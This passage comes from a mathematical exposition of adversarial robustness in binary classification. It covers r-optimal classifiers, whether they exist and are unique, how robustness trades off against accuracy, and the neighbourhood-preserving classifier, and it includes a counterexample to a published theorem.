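If the two optimal sets are exactly $2r$ apart, a midpoint between them is within $r$ of both, so Yang and colleagues' definition of the classifier gives it two labels. Either label is acceptable under their measure of astuteness, which requires only a robustness radius of at least $r$. If astuteness is defined with closed balls, one of the two inputs the midpoint lies between must fail, whichever label the midpoint gets.

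Whether the attacker can move inputs by exactly $r$ or only by less makes no difference to the best astuteness in the running example, where any single input has probability zero. It can matter when single points carry probability. In *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021) place four equally likely points at the corners of a square with side $2r$ and give opposite corners the same label. Their attacker moves inputs by less than $r$, so the balls around the corners do not overlap and a classifier can be astute at all four. If the attacker can move inputs by exactly $r$, the balls around neighbouring corners touch, and each positive corner conflicts with both negative ones. The lightest cover then has weight 0.5, so the best astuteness falls from 1 to 0.5.

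If the distance between the sets must be strictly greater than $2r$, which avoids the ambiguous midpoint, there may be no best pair of sets. In the running example at $r=0.2$, starting the negative set at $0.65+s$ instead of 0.65 gives an astuteness of $0.85-s$. Every positive $s$ satisfies the stricter requirement, and a smaller one is always better, but $s=0$ is not allowed. Requiring only that any two points, one from each set, are more than $2r$ apart avoids this problem, since the sets can leave out the endpoint 0.25 while the distance between them remains exactly $2r$. A finite sample may not locate the border precisely enough when the sets are exactly $2r$ apart, so Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri define r-consistency by comparing a rule's astuteness at a radius slightly below $r$ with the best astuteness at $r$.

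### Does a best classifier always exist?

The optimality proof assumed that some pair of sets attains the maximum. This holds for finitely many inputs, because there are only finitely many edge-free sets to compare, but in general it needs a proof. The Bayes classifier exists because we can choose the better label at each input separately. We can't do this for astuteness, because astuteness at an input depends on the labels throughout a ball around it.

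Awasthi and colleagues prove that an r-optimal classifier exists in Euclidean space, for perturbations of size up to and including $r$ in any norm, if the inputs of at least one class have a density. The original 2021 theorem lacked the density condition, which a later correction added. The proof starts from a sequence of classifiers whose astuteness approaches the best possible value. For each classifier, the inputs that an attacker can push into the positive region form a union of balls of radius $r$. Such unions have boundaries of zero volume, so the sequence has a subsequence along which the unions converge outside a set of zero volume. A class whose inputs have a density has probability zero on that set. The classifier that predicts $+1$ wherever infinitely many members of the subsequence do is then optimal.

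The theorem that Frank cites for the best attack also shows, without a density condition, that there is always a classifier that attains one side of the equation and an attack that attains the other.

Bungert and colleagues prove that some classifier minimises the error under attack when attackers move inputs by less than $r$, a case that Awasthi and colleagues had left open. The result covers many metric spaces, and in Euclidean space it applies whenever the data have a density or consist of finitely many points. They write the error under attack as the ordinary error plus the probability of correctly classified inputs that lie within $r$ of the other label's region. The added term acts like the length of the decision boundary, weighted by the data. They then allow fractional labels between 0 and 1, which makes the problem convex, and show that a solution exists. Thresholding these labels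 at almost any value gives a classifier that solves the original problem.

Some r-optimal classifiers have very irregular borders, but more regular ones exist in several settings. Under the conditions of their theorem, Awasthi and colleagues show that there is an r-optimal classifier in which every point labelled $+1$ lies in a ball of radius $r$ labelled entirely $+1$, and another with the same property for $-1$. In Euclidean space, Bungert and colleagues construct one whose border has a continuously varying direction. Frank shows that on a line, if both classes have densities, some r-optimal classifier divides the line into labelled intervals that are all longer than $2r$. A shorter interval contains no ball of radius $r$, so no input in it is robust, and relabelling it does not lower astuteness.

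In the plane, this is not always possible for both labels at once. In the square example, for every r-optimal classifier, a ball that touches the border from inside its own region can have a radius of at most about $0.41r$ on at least one side.

### How many r-optimal classifiers are there?

In the four-node example at $r=0.1$, a classifier that predicts $+1$ up to 0.12 and $-1$ beyond has astuteness 0.60. A classifier with its border at 0.18 has the same astuteness, so maximising astuteness doesn't determine which to use. The two differ at $b$, where neither is robust. The classifier with its border at 0.12 gives $b$ its more likely label and has accuracy 0.90, equal to the Bayes accuracy, while the other has accuracy 0.70.

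If two classifiers are r-optimal, so are the classifier that predicts $+1$ where either does and the one that predicts $+1$ only where both do. From this, Bungert and colleagues derive a largest and a smallest r-optimal positive region, each unique up to sets of measure zero under their reference measure. The r-optimal classifiers between these extremes may have little in common. Frank's notion of uniqueness ignores differences that cannot affect r-optimality. Two r-optimal classifiers are *equivalent up to degeneracy* if every classifier that agrees with both of them wherever they agree with each other is also r-optimal. The classifiers with borders at 0.12 and 0.18 are equivalent in this sense, because the labels between the borders do not affect astuteness at any input.

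Frank also gives an example where the inputs are uniform on the interval from $-1$ to $1$, and $\eta$ is $\frac14$ up to 0 and $\frac34$ above it. The Bayes classifier is essentially unique, with its border at 0. For any $r$ up to $\frac13$, every border between $-r$ and $r$ gives the same astuteness, $\frac34(1-r)$, because moving the border to the right loses as many positive inputs classified correctly under attack as it gains negative ones. A classifier that mixes the labels between $-r$ and $r$ does worse, so the r-optimal classifiers are not equivalent. For data with a density, Frank proves that the r-optimal classifier is unique up to degeneracy exactly when all r-optimal classifiers have the same error under attack on the negative class, or all have the same error under attack on the positive class.

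The r-optimal classifier can also fail to be unique at just one radius. Suppose that on the interval from $-1$ to $1$ the density of negative examples is $\frac16(1+x)$ and that of positive examples is $\frac13(1-x)$. Up to a radius of about 0.22, the best classifier predicts $+1$ to the left of $\frac13(1+r)$, and its error under attack is $\frac29(1+r)^2$. At larger radii, predicting $+1$ everywhere is better, with an error of $\frac13$. At the radius where the two errors are equal, both classifiers are r-optimal, and after any further increase in $r$ the target has no decision boundary.

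Even when the r-optimal classifier is unique in Frank's sense, its accuracy may not be determined. In another of her examples, negative examples have density $\frac15$ on the interval from $-\frac14$ to $\frac14$, and positive ones have density $\frac35$ on the rest of the interval from $-1$ to $1$. At $r=\frac18$, always predicting $+1$ is r-optimal and has accuracy 0.9. Predicting $-1$ between $-\frac18$ and $\frac18$ and $+1$ elsewhere has the same astuteness but an accuracy of 0.95. Frank gives the difference in accuracy as about 0.2, but it cannot exceed 0.1, the probability of the whole negative class.

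Uniqueness matters in practice because developers train neural networks on substitutes for astuteness, which is intractable to maximise directly. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) shows that, for data with a density, minimising a convex substitute under attack is guaranteed to lead to the best astuteness if and only if the r-optimal classifier is unique up to degeneracy. The paper describes the general question of which well-behaved distributions have this uniqueness property as an open problem.

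## Why can the r-optimal classifier sacrifice accuracy where the classes lie close together?

The r-optimal classifier of Yang and colleagues cannot be astute at two oppositely labelled inputs that are less than $2r$ apart. If no other inputs are nearby, it is astute only at the more probable one. If the two are more than $r$ apart, the less probable input lies outside the ball of radius $r$ around the other, so the classifier can still label it correctly. If they are $r$ or less apart, the less probable input lies inside that ball, where the classifier predicts the opposite label everywhere, so the classifier misclassifies it even without an attack.

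### Three inputs on a line

Let the input 0 have label $+1$ and probability 0.6, the input 1 label $-1$ and probability 0.1, and the input 5 label $-1$ and probability 0.3. With $r=1$, no classifier is astute at both 0 and 1, and astuteness at 0 counts for more because 0 is more probable. The closed ball around 0 runs from $-1$ to 1, so a classifier that is astute at 0 must give the input 1 the wrong label, $+1$. A classifier that switches from $+1$ to $-1$ at 3 is r-optimal, and its accuracy and astuteness are both 0.9.

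A classifier that switches labels at 0.5 has accuracy 1. An attacker can push the input 0 above 0.5 and the input 1 below it, so the classifier is astute only at 5 and its astuteness is 0.3. Every classifier with accuracy 1 has this weakness, because it must label 0 and 1 differently. Raising accuracy from 0.9 to 1 therefore lowers astuteness by 0.6.

Other radii give different results on the same data:

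| Radius $r$ | Best astuteness | Accuracy of the r-optimal classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| from 0.5 to below 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 or 1 |
| from 1 to below 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| from 2.5 to below 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 or 0.9 |
| 5 or more | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Two rows list two accuracies because maximising astuteness does not determine every label. At $r=0.75$, the borders at 0.8 and at 3 both give an astuteness of 0.9, but only the border at 0.8 classifies the input 1 correctly. Frank points out that choosing carefully among r-optimal classifiers can reduce the conflict between robustness and accuracy. At $r=1$ there is no such choice.

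### When the border moves and when it disappears

For data with densities on a line, the best border $b$ between $-1$ on the left and $+1$ on the right has to satisfy the matching condition from earlier:

$$p_-(b-r)=p_+(b+r).$$

A border can satisfy this condition and still be the worst one nearby. Frank therefore adds a second-order condition, $p_+'(b+r)\ge p_-'(b-r)$.

The Bayes border $b_0$ satisfies $p_-(b_0)=p_+(b_0)$. It also satisfies the matching condition at radius $r$ if $p_-(b_0-r)=p_+(b_0+r)$, which holds at every radius when the two densities are mirror images of each other about $b_0$. The earlier example, with inputs uniform on $[0,1]$ and $\eta(x)=x$, has this symmetry because $p_+(x)=x$ and $p_-(x)=1-x$. The matching condition becomes $1-b+r=b+r$, so $b=\frac12$ for every $r$. A border with the positive side on the left would also have to be at $\frac12$, but it fails the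 second-order condition. The only candidates for the r-optimal classifier are therefore the Bayes border and the two constant classifiers.

The Bayes border has an accuracy of 0.75, and its astuteness is

$$2\int_0^{\frac12-r}(1-x)\,dx=\tfrac34-r-r^2.$$

A constant classifier has an astuteness of 0.5 at every radius, which equals the Bayes classifier's astuteness at $r=(\sqrt2-1)/2\approx0.207$. Below this radius the Bayes classifier is r-optimal, so accuracy and astuteness do not conflict. At $r=0.21$ the Bayes classifier's astuteness is 0.496, so a constant classifier is r-optimal. Choosing it over the Bayes classifier raises astuteness by 0.004 and lowers accuracy from 0.75 to 0.5. Choosing a different r-optimal classifier does not avoid this loss, because Frank's results imply that, on data like these, all r-optimal classifiers are constant across the whole interval.

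When the densities are not mirror images, the border moves. García Trillos and Murray (2020), in *Adversarial Classification*, differentiate the matching condition with respect to the radius to find the speed of the border. As $r$ starts to grow from zero, it is

$$\frac{db}{dr}=-\frac{p'(b)}{p_+'(b)-p_-'(b)},\qquad p=p_++p_-.$$

The denominator is positive at a Bayes border of this kind, so the border moves towards sparser data. It moves fast where the two densities cross at a shallow angle. García Trillos and Murray prove that, under mild assumptions, following this movement from the Bayes border gives the r-optimal classifier up to some positive radius. But the method cannot detect jumps. For $\eta(x)=x$ it leaves the border at $\frac12$ even at radii above 0.207, when the border should vanish.

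In the earlier example of two normal distributions with a common mean, the borders move outwards as $r$ grows, into regions where data are sparser. They initially move $\frac53$ times as fast as $r$ grows. Replacing the Bayes classifier with the r-optimal classifier at $r=0.5$ lowers accuracy from 0.661 to 0.611 and raises astuteness at 0.5 from 0.481 to 0.545.

When $\eta$ varies smoothly, small shifts of the decision border lose little accuracy, because the two labels are almost equally likely next to the Bayes border. The loss grows roughly with the square of the shift. In Frank's example where the border disappears at a radius of about 0.22, accuracy falls only from 0.778 to 0.776 as the radius grows to that point, then drops to 0.667.

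Nearly all of the loss in that example therefore comes from the border disappearing. Frank proves that borders tend to disappear as the radius $r$ grows, when the inputs fill an interval and no label is certain. Under these conditions, neither the number of intervals labelled $+1$ nor the number labelled $-1$ can increase with $r$.

In more than one dimension, the shape of the border matters too. García Trillos and Murray find that a border starts to move towards sparser data and to straighten where it bends. Their proof that this movement leads to the r-optimal classifier assumes that a smooth solution exists. Accuracy probably suffers most at sharp bends and where one class extends a narrow strip into the other.

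### A bound on the lost accuracy

Let $f$ be r-optimal and let $h$ be any classifier with the Bayes accuracy. Then

$$A(f,\mathcal D)\ \ge\ A_r(f,\mathcal D)\ \ge\ A_r(h,\mathcal D)\ \ge\ A(h,\mathcal D)-P\big[h\text{ is not constant on }B(x,r)\big].$$

The first inequality holds because astuteness never exceeds accuracy, and the second because $f$ maximises astuteness. The third holds because $h$ is astute at every point where it is correct and is constant on the ball around that point.

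Now choose $h$ to be the neighbourhood-preserving classifier, which gives every point the Bayes label of the nearest point of the support. The *class distance* of an input in the support is the distance to the nearest point of the support with the opposite Bayes label. By the triangle inequality, $h$ is constant on the ball of radius $r$ around any input whose class distance exceeds $2r$. With $g^*$ as the Bayes classifier,

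$$A(g^*,\mathcal D)-A(f,\mathcal D)\ \le\ P\big[\text{class distance of }x\le 2r\big].$$

If every class distance exceeds $2r$, the r-optimal classifier loses no accuracy.

Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, prove that the r-optimal classifier's accuracy loss is at most the probability that $h$ is not robust. That probability is often smaller than the probability that the class distance is at most $2r$. For $\eta(x)=x$ at $r=0.21$, 84% of inputs have a class distance of at most $2r$ and 42% are within $r$ of the Bayes border, while the actual loss is 0.25. The same chain of inequalities shows that the astuteness of $h$ is below the best possible by at most the probability that $h$ is not robust.

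Chowdhury and Urner's bound limits how much accuracy the r-optimal classifier loses, but not where it loses it. Suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the probability $\eta$ of the label $+1$ is 0.9 on the left half and 0.49 on the right half. The Bayes classifier predicts $-1$ on the right half and has accuracy 0.705. If an attacker can move inputs by up to $r=0.02$, the best classifier that predicts both labels has astuteness 0.685. Always predicting $+1$ has astuteness 0.695, so the constant classifier is r-optimal. Its accuracy is also 0.695, which is 0.01 below the Bayes classifier's and within the bound of 0.04. Yet it disagrees with the Bayes classifier on half of all inputs, including some that are 25 times as far from the Bayes border as the attacker can reach. Chowdhury and Urner prove that the two classifiers can disagree on half of all inputs however small the bound is.

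If every label is certain, every disagreement with the Bayes classifier is an error, so the bound on lost accuracy also limits how often the two classifiers disagree. The loss can still depend sharply on the radius. Suppose the input $-1$ has label $+1$ and probability 0.49, another 0.01 of positive probability is spread evenly from $-1$ to $-0.01$, and the negative examples mirror the positive ones about 0. At $r=0.99$, the Bayes classifier with its border at 0 is fragile on slightly less than 0.02 of the probability, so an r-optimal classifier loses at most that much accuracy.

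At $r=1.02$, all the data fit into an interval of length 2, which is shorter than $2r$, so a classifier can be robust at inputs it labels $+1$ or at inputs it labels $-1$, but not both. The highest possible astuteness is 0.5, which a classifier reaches by being robust and correct on one entire class. If that is the positive class, robustness at the inputs next to $-0.01$ forces the label $+1$ almost as far as 1.01, which covers the entire negative class. Accuracy falls to 0.5 because the radius grew by 3% and 2% of the data lie between the two main groups. Chowdhury and Urner prove that such distributions exist for any tolerance, even when there is a gap between the classes.

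When the input determines the label, the unavoidable loss of accuracy occurs only at inputs whose class distance is at most $r$, not $2r$. Changing any r-optimal classifier to give the Bayes label to every input in the support with a class distance above $r$ keeps it r-optimal. If the original classifier was astute at an input, any relabelled input within $r$ of it must have the same Bayes label, so the new classifier is astute there too. The new classifier can be wrong only at inputs in the support whose class distance is at most $r$.

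Frank bounds the loss in accuracy and also shows where it occurs. Suppose the Bayes classifier and the r-optimal classifier on a line both have $M$ positive intervals, and each border of the r-optimal classifier is within $r$ of the corresponding Bayes border. Then the two classifiers disagree only on inputs within $r$ of a Bayes border, and the loss is at most $4rMK$, where $K$ is an upper bound on the class densities.

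### One radius for the whole distribution

In 2021, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri objected to using a single radius when some parts of the data are better separated than others. Their example has a negative cluster with one positive cluster close to it and another far away. A large radius makes the robustness regions of the close clusters overlap, which lowers accuracy. A small radius avoids this, but it requires little robustness at the distant cluster, where a classifier could resist much larger perturbations.

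The three inputs on a line show both problems. At $r=1$, the r-optimal classifier misclassifies the input 1. At $r=0.4$, it classifies all three inputs correctly, but its border may be needlessly close to the input 5. For example, a classifier that predicts $+1$ up to 0.5, $-1$ up to 1.5, $+1$ up to 4.5 and $-1$ beyond has an astuteness of 1 at this radius. But a perturbation slightly larger than 0.5 can change its prediction at 5, although the nearest positive input is five units away.

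Chowdhury and Urner give a similar example in the plane. The labels depend on height, and the classes are 0.2 apart on the left and 1.1 apart on the right. A horizontal border halfway between the classes on the left is r-optimal at every radius up to 0.1, but on the right it passes 0.1 from one input when it could be 0.55 away.

One defence of the fixed radius is that accuracy may be worth little on inputs an attacker can always flip. In the three-input example, an input of 1 may be a genuine negative example or a positive one that an attacker moved from 0. If the attacker moves a share $q$ of all inputs, these two cases have probabilities $0.1(1-q)$ and $0.6q$, so $+1$ is the better guess once $q$ exceeds $\frac17$.

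On this reply, which classifier is better depends on how often attacks occur. If an attacker perturbs a share $q$ of the inputs as harmfully as possible, a classifier is right with probability $(1-q)A+qA_r$. The last column of the table gives the share above which the r-optimal classifier is better than the Bayes classifier. In the three-input example, the Bayes classifier is the one with its border at 0.5.

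| Data | Bayes: accuracy, astuteness | r-optimal: accuracy, astuteness | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three inputs, $r=1$ | 1, 0.3 | 0.9, 0.9 | 14% |
| Two normal distributions, $r=0.5$ | 0.661, 0.481 | 0.611, 0.545 | 44% |
| $\eta(x)=x$, $r=0.21$ | 0.75, 0.496 | 0.5, 0.5 | 98% |

The reply is convincing for the three inputs, where one attack in seven is enough to justify the r-optimal choice. It is weak for $\eta(x)=x$, because the constant classifier is preferable only if nearly every input is attacked. The reply also leaves out the distant cluster, where a small radius gives up robustness that could be gained without losing accuracy.

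### Trade-offs in the target and trade-offs in training

Training neural networks to resist attacks often lowers their ordinary accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example where no amount of data would remove the loss. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p$, say 0.95, and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ weak features is normally distributed with mean $my$ and variance 1, where $m$ is small. With $d=10{,}000$ and $m=0.03$, each weak feature alone predicts the label only slightly better than chance, but their average has the right sign more than 99% of the time.

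The attacker may change each feature by $2m$, here 0.06. This is enough to reverse the means of all the weak features but hardly changes the strong one. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with an accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has an astuteness of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\delta$. For $p=0.95$, a classifier that is right on 99% of inputs is right on at most 19% under attack.

To prove this, let $e_1$ be the classifier's error rate when the strong feature is right and $e_2$ its error rate when the strong feature is misleading, so that $pe_1+(1-p)e_2\le\delta$. Reversing the weak features of an input whose strong feature is right makes it look exactly like an ordinary input of the other class whose strong feature is misleading. The classifier assigns such an input to the other class with probability $1-e_2$, so it is right about the attacked input with probability $e_2$. If the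 original input's strong feature is misleading, the same argument shows that the classifier is right about the attacked input with probability $e_1$. Its astuteness is therefore at most $pe_2+(1-p)e_1$, which is at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\delta$ because $p\ge\frac12$.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature has accuracy and astuteness $p$ at any radius below 1. If the radius is also at least $2m$, the theorem implies that no classifier has higher astuteness and that every classifier with astuteness $p$ has accuracy exactly $p$. The r-optimal classifier therefore has accuracy $p = 0.95$, while the Bayes classifier's accuracy exceeds 0.99. Typical inputs of the two classes look different, but most inputs are within $2m$ of the Bayes border when distance is measured by the largest change in any feature.

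Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, give an example with strips of width $r$, where each strip has one certain label and the labels alternate. The Bayes classifier has accuracy $A=1$ and astuteness $A_r=0$, while a constant classifier has 0.5 for both. Their training method, TRADES, penalises correct predictions that a small perturbation can change, with an adjustable weight $\beta$. The goal is to maximise $(1-\beta)A+\beta A_r$, the same expression as for an attacker who perturbs a share $\beta$ of the inputs. On the strips, a small $\beta$ leads to the Bayes classifier and a large one to the constant classifier. In practice, TRADES optimises smooth substitutes for both terms.

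In both examples, the conflict between accuracy and robustness is part of the target. Chowdhury and Urner (2022) argue in *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the robustness requirement is flawed, because the data may justify a classifier changing its label under a small perturbation. Tsipras and colleagues question the common assumption that humans prove perfectly accurate and robust classifiers exist. On some benchmarks, people are less accurate than machine learning models, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore.

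A learning rule can also lose astuteness when its target does not have to trade accuracy for robustness. In 2020, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri considered three explanations for adversarial examples: classes that really are close together, too little data, and unsuitable training algorithms. They concluded that the algorithms are the main cause for non-parametric methods. For instance, the histogram classifier stays fragile next to the gap in the running example however much data it has.

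The same holds for the data with $\eta(x)=x$, which have no gap. The Bayes classifier is r-optimal at $r=0.1$, but the 1-nearest-neighbour rule has lower accuracy and astuteness because it bases each prediction on a single noisy label. Averaging over enough neighbours improves both.

Experiments with neural networks are harder to interpret. In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarial training on training sets of different sizes. With few examples, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy, especially on the handwritten digits of MNIST. With more examples the benefit shrank, and eventually the adversarially trained networks became less accurate than the ordinary ones. A shortage of data alone would not explain this pattern, since more data should then have narrowed the gap. The pattern is consistent with a conflict between accuracy and robustness in the target itself,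 but a training method that finds poor robust classifiers could also produce it.

The bound on lost accuracy can help to separate these explanations, because the r-optimal classifier cannot lose more ordinary accuracy than the probability that an input lies within $2r$ of a differently labelled one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Frank reported in 2024 that the best methods reached 71% accuracy when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8/255, compared with over 99% without an attacker. If differently labelled photographs always differ by more than 16/255 in at least one colour value, the best possible astuteness is 1, and the remaining 29 points come from limited data or from training.

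## What does the neighbourhood-preserving classifier do instead?

A fixed radius can be too large for inputs near the other class and too small for inputs far from it. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) drop the radius and instead fix the accuracy by requiring the classifier to agree with the Bayes classifier on the support. Outside the support, its labels are meant to make each input robust over as large a region as its surroundings allow. In their example, images of dogs are closer to images of cats than to images of airplanes, so the decision boundary should leave a wider margin between dogs and airplanes than between dogs and cats.

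### The label of the nearest data point

Let $X^+$, $X^-$ and $X^0$ be the points of the support where $\eta$ is above, below and equal to one half. Write $d(z,A)$ for the distance from a point $z$ to the nearest point of a set $A$. The neighbourhood-preserving classifier is

$$h(z)=+1\ \text{ if }\ d(z,X^+\cup X^0)\le d(z,X^-),\qquad h(z)=-1\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

If only finitely many inputs occur, $h$ is the 1-nearest-neighbour rule applied to the support, with the Bayes label at each point. In the earlier three-input example, 0 has label $+1$ and the inputs 1 and 5 have label $-1$, so $h$ predicts $+1$ up to 0.5 and $-1$ beyond. It classifies all three inputs correctly, whereas the r-optimal classifier at $r=1$ misclassifies the input 1. The border's position does not depend on the probabilities of the three inputs.

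When every label is certain, the border of $h$ consists of the points equally far from both classes. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) calls this set the *decision axis* and describes it as the most robust border for a given norm. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) proves that the 1-nearest-neighbour rule is robust when labels are certain. Chowdhury and Urner proposed a similar target, the margin-canonical Bayes classifier, at about the same time as Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri.

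### A region for every input

To measure the robustness of $h$, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri replace the ball around each input with a region that depends on the data. For $x$ in $X^+$, the *neighbourhood-preserving region* is

$$V_x=\{z:\ d(z,x)<d(z,\,X^-\cup X^0)\},$$

the points nearer to $x$ than to any point of the support with the opposite Bayes label or with $\eta=\frac12$. The definition for $x$ in $X^-$ exchanges $X^-$ and $X^+$. Where $\eta(x)=\frac12$, the region contains only $x$, because either label is equally good there and a requirement to protect one of them would be arbitrary.

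In the three-input example, a point is nearer to 0 than to 1 if it lies to the left of 0.5, and every such point is also nearer to 0 than to 5. The input 1 competes only with 0, since 5 has the same label as 1. The same holds for 5, whose midpoint with 0 is 2.5. The regions are

$$V_0=(-\infty,\,0.5),\qquad V_1=(0.5,\,\infty),\qquad V_5=(2.5,\,\infty).$$

Unlike a ball, a region can extend without limit on a side with no opposing data. Regions of inputs with the same label can overlap. In Euclidean space, each opposing point excludes a half-space, so the regions are convex.

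Kim, Parviainen and Malde (2020), in *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary*, had already limited the attacker in a similar way. Their attacker must keep a perturbed input within a fixed distance of the original data point and inside its *Voronoi cell*, the part of space nearer to that point than to any other data point. Without the second restriction, an attacker allowed a large enough distance can turn an input into a genuine data point of another class. They prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier is maximally robust against their attacker on the training data. The regions $V_x$ are larger than Voronoi cells because only data points with a different label limit them.

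Astuteness over the regions is the probability that a classifier gives the correct label to every point of $V_x$:

$$A_V(f,\mathcal D)=P_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\big[f(z)=y\ \text{ for all } z\in V_x\big].$$

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's accuracy theorem states that $A_V(h,\mathcal D)$ equals the Bayes accuracy. To prove it, take $x$ in $X^+$ and $z$ in $V_x$. Then

$$d(z,X^+)\ \le\ d(z,x)\ <\ d(z,X^-),$$

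so $h(z)=+1$. Since $h$ predicts $+1$ on the whole region, it is correct there with probability $\eta(x)$. The same argument gives probability $1-\eta(x)$ for $x$ in $X^-$. Where $\eta(x)=\frac12$, only the label of $x$ matters, and it is right half of the time. Averaging these probabilities over the inputs gives the Bayes accuracy. No classifier can do better, since astuteness never exceeds accuracy.

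The proof assumes that $V_x$ contains $x$, which requires that no input has oppositely labelled inputs arbitrarily close to it. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri state the theorem for any data distribution, but it fails without some condition like this. Suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and $\eta$ is 1 at every rational number and 0 elsewhere. A random input is irrational with probability 1, so always predicting $-1$ has accuracy 1. But rational numbers lie arbitrarily close to every input, so the distance to $X^+$ is zero everywhere. The tie rule then makes $h$ predict $+1$ everywhere, so its accuracy is 0.

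*Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Adaptive Robustness* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, assumes that $\eta$ is continuous, which rules this example out. A single jump between the classes is harmless too, because only inputs exactly at the jump have opposing data arbitrarily close. The earlier version also starts from a more general definition, in which a collection of regions is *neighbourhood-preserving* if every point in the region of $x$ is nearer to $x$ than to any oppositely labelled point of the support. Infinitely many collections satisfy this, and $h$ has the best possible astuteness for all of them because all such regions lie inside $V_x$.

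### Half the class distance

The regions have no radius, but we can still ask how far an attacker has to move an input to change the prediction of $h$. Let $c(x)$ be the class distance of an input $x$, and let $z$ be any point with $d(x,z)<c(x)/2$. For every point $u$ of the support whose Bayes label differs from that of $x$, the triangle inequality gives

$$d(z,u)\ \ge\ d(x,u)-d(x,z)\ \ge\ c(x)-d(x,z)\ >\ d(x,z).$$

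No point with the other label is as near to $z$ as $x$ is, so $h$ gives $z$ the same label as $x$. The robustness radius cannot exceed $c(x)$ either, because $h$ changes its label on reaching the opposing data. Therefore

$$\tfrac12\,c(x)\ \le\ \rho(h,x)\ \le\ c(x).$$

Both ends of this range occur. In the three-input example, the input 0 has class distance 1 and robustness radius 0.5. The input 5 has class distance 5 and radius 4.5, because the input 1 extends the region labelled $-1$ towards 0. Where data fill the space between an input and the border, as with $\eta(x)=x$, the radius equals the class distance.

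Suppose that $\eta$ is continuous and never equals $\frac12$, and let $c_{\min}$ be the smallest class distance. The lower bound then implies that every input has a robustness radius of at least $c_{\min}/2$ under $h$. In a normed space, no other classifier with Bayes accuracy has a larger worst-case radius. Such a classifier gives almost every input its Bayes label, so we can find two inputs that it labels differently and whose distance is as close to $c_{\min}$ as we like. It must label their midpoint differently from at least one of them, so its radius at that input is at most half the distance between them.

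The condition on $\eta$ is necessary. Suppose the input 0 always has label $+1$, the input 1.2 always has label $-1$, and the input 1 has either label with equal probability. By convention $h$ labels the input 1 positive, which places a border at 1.1, only 0.1 from the inputs 1 and 1.2. Labelling the input 1 negative gives the same accuracy and moves the border to 0.5, so every input has a radius of at least 0.5.

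The bound also shows that the classifier is as astute as the r-optimal one when the classes are far enough apart. On r-separated data, a perturbation of size $r$ leaves an input nearer to its original position than to any input of the other class. So $h$ is correct under every such perturbation, and its astuteness at $r$ is 1. If labels are noisy but every class distance exceeds $2r$, the astuteness of $h$ equals the Bayes accuracy, which is again the highest possible value.

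In the running picture, the smallest distance between classes is 0.25, so the border of $h$ at 0.375 is r-optimal at every radius below 0.125. At $r=0.1$, any border between 0.35 and 0.4 is also r-optimal, but only the border at 0.375 stays r-optimal as $r$ approaches 0.125.

Beyond that radius, $h$ has lower astuteness than the r-optimal classifier. The astuteness of $h$ is $1-3(r-0.125)$ up to $r=0.375$, because it loses inputs on both sides of its border. The r-optimal classifier loses only the sparser negative inputs, and at $r=0.375$ its astuteness is 0.5, compared with 0.25 for $h$.

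### Are these the largest possible regions?

The accuracy theorem is weak unless the regions are large. If every region contained only the input itself, any classifier with Bayes accuracy would satisfy it. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri therefore add a second theorem, which they summarise in their abstract as a claim that $h$ maximises the size of its robustness regions among classifiers with Bayes accuracy.

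Their Theorem 5 concerns a classifier $f$ and any collection of regions $U_x$ over which the astuteness of $f$ equals the Bayes accuracy. It states that $V_x\not\subset U_x$ for some input $x$ in the support. "In particular," they add, $V_x$ cannot be a strict subset of $U_x$ for every $x$. If $\not\subset$ means "is not contained in", the theorem is false, since $f=h$ and $U_x=V_x$ satisfy its assumption by the accuracy theorem, and each $V_x$ is then contained in $U_x$. The second claim is the one worth testing: no classifier can have astuteness equal to the Bayes accuracy over regions strictly larger than $V_x$ at every input.

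Four points in the plane are enough for a test. Let $(0,0)$ and $(10,0)$ have label $+1$, and let $(0,1)$ and $(10,1)$ have label $-1$, each with probability one quarter. Every point below height 0.5 is nearest to a positive input and every point above it to a negative one, so the border of $h$ is the horizontal line at 0.5. A point $(a,b)$ lies in the region of $(0,0)$ if it is nearer to $(0,0)$ than to both negative inputs, which means

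$$b<\tfrac12\qquad\text{and}\qquad 20a+2b<101.$$

The second condition excludes part of the lower half-plane. For example, the point $(6,0)$ is 6 away from $(0,0)$ but only about 4.1 away from the negative input $(10,1)$, so it is outside the region of $(0,0)$. The classifier $h$ still labels it $+1$ because the positive input $(10,0)$ is even nearer, at distance 4.

By symmetry, each of the other three regions is also strictly contained in its half-plane. Let $U_x$ be the open half-plane below 0.5 for both positive inputs and the one above 0.5 for both negative inputs. The classifier $h$ gives the correct label throughout these half-planes, so its astuteness over them is 1, the Bayes accuracy. Since each $U_x$ strictly contains $V_x$, $h$ is a counterexample to the printed theorem, which is therefore false.

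The mistake is in one step of the appendix proof, where Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri assert that if $U_x$ is strictly larger than $V_x$, it must intersect the region of some oppositely labelled input. No classifier can satisfy both requirements where two such regions overlap. In the example, $U_{(0,0)}$ is larger than $V_{(0,0)}$ but meets only regions of positive inputs. The definition of $V_x$ compares the distance to $x$ with the distance to oppositely labelled inputs, whereas $h$ uses the nearest input of either label. A point can be nearer to an oppositely labelled input than to $x$ and still be nearest to another input with the same label as $x$.

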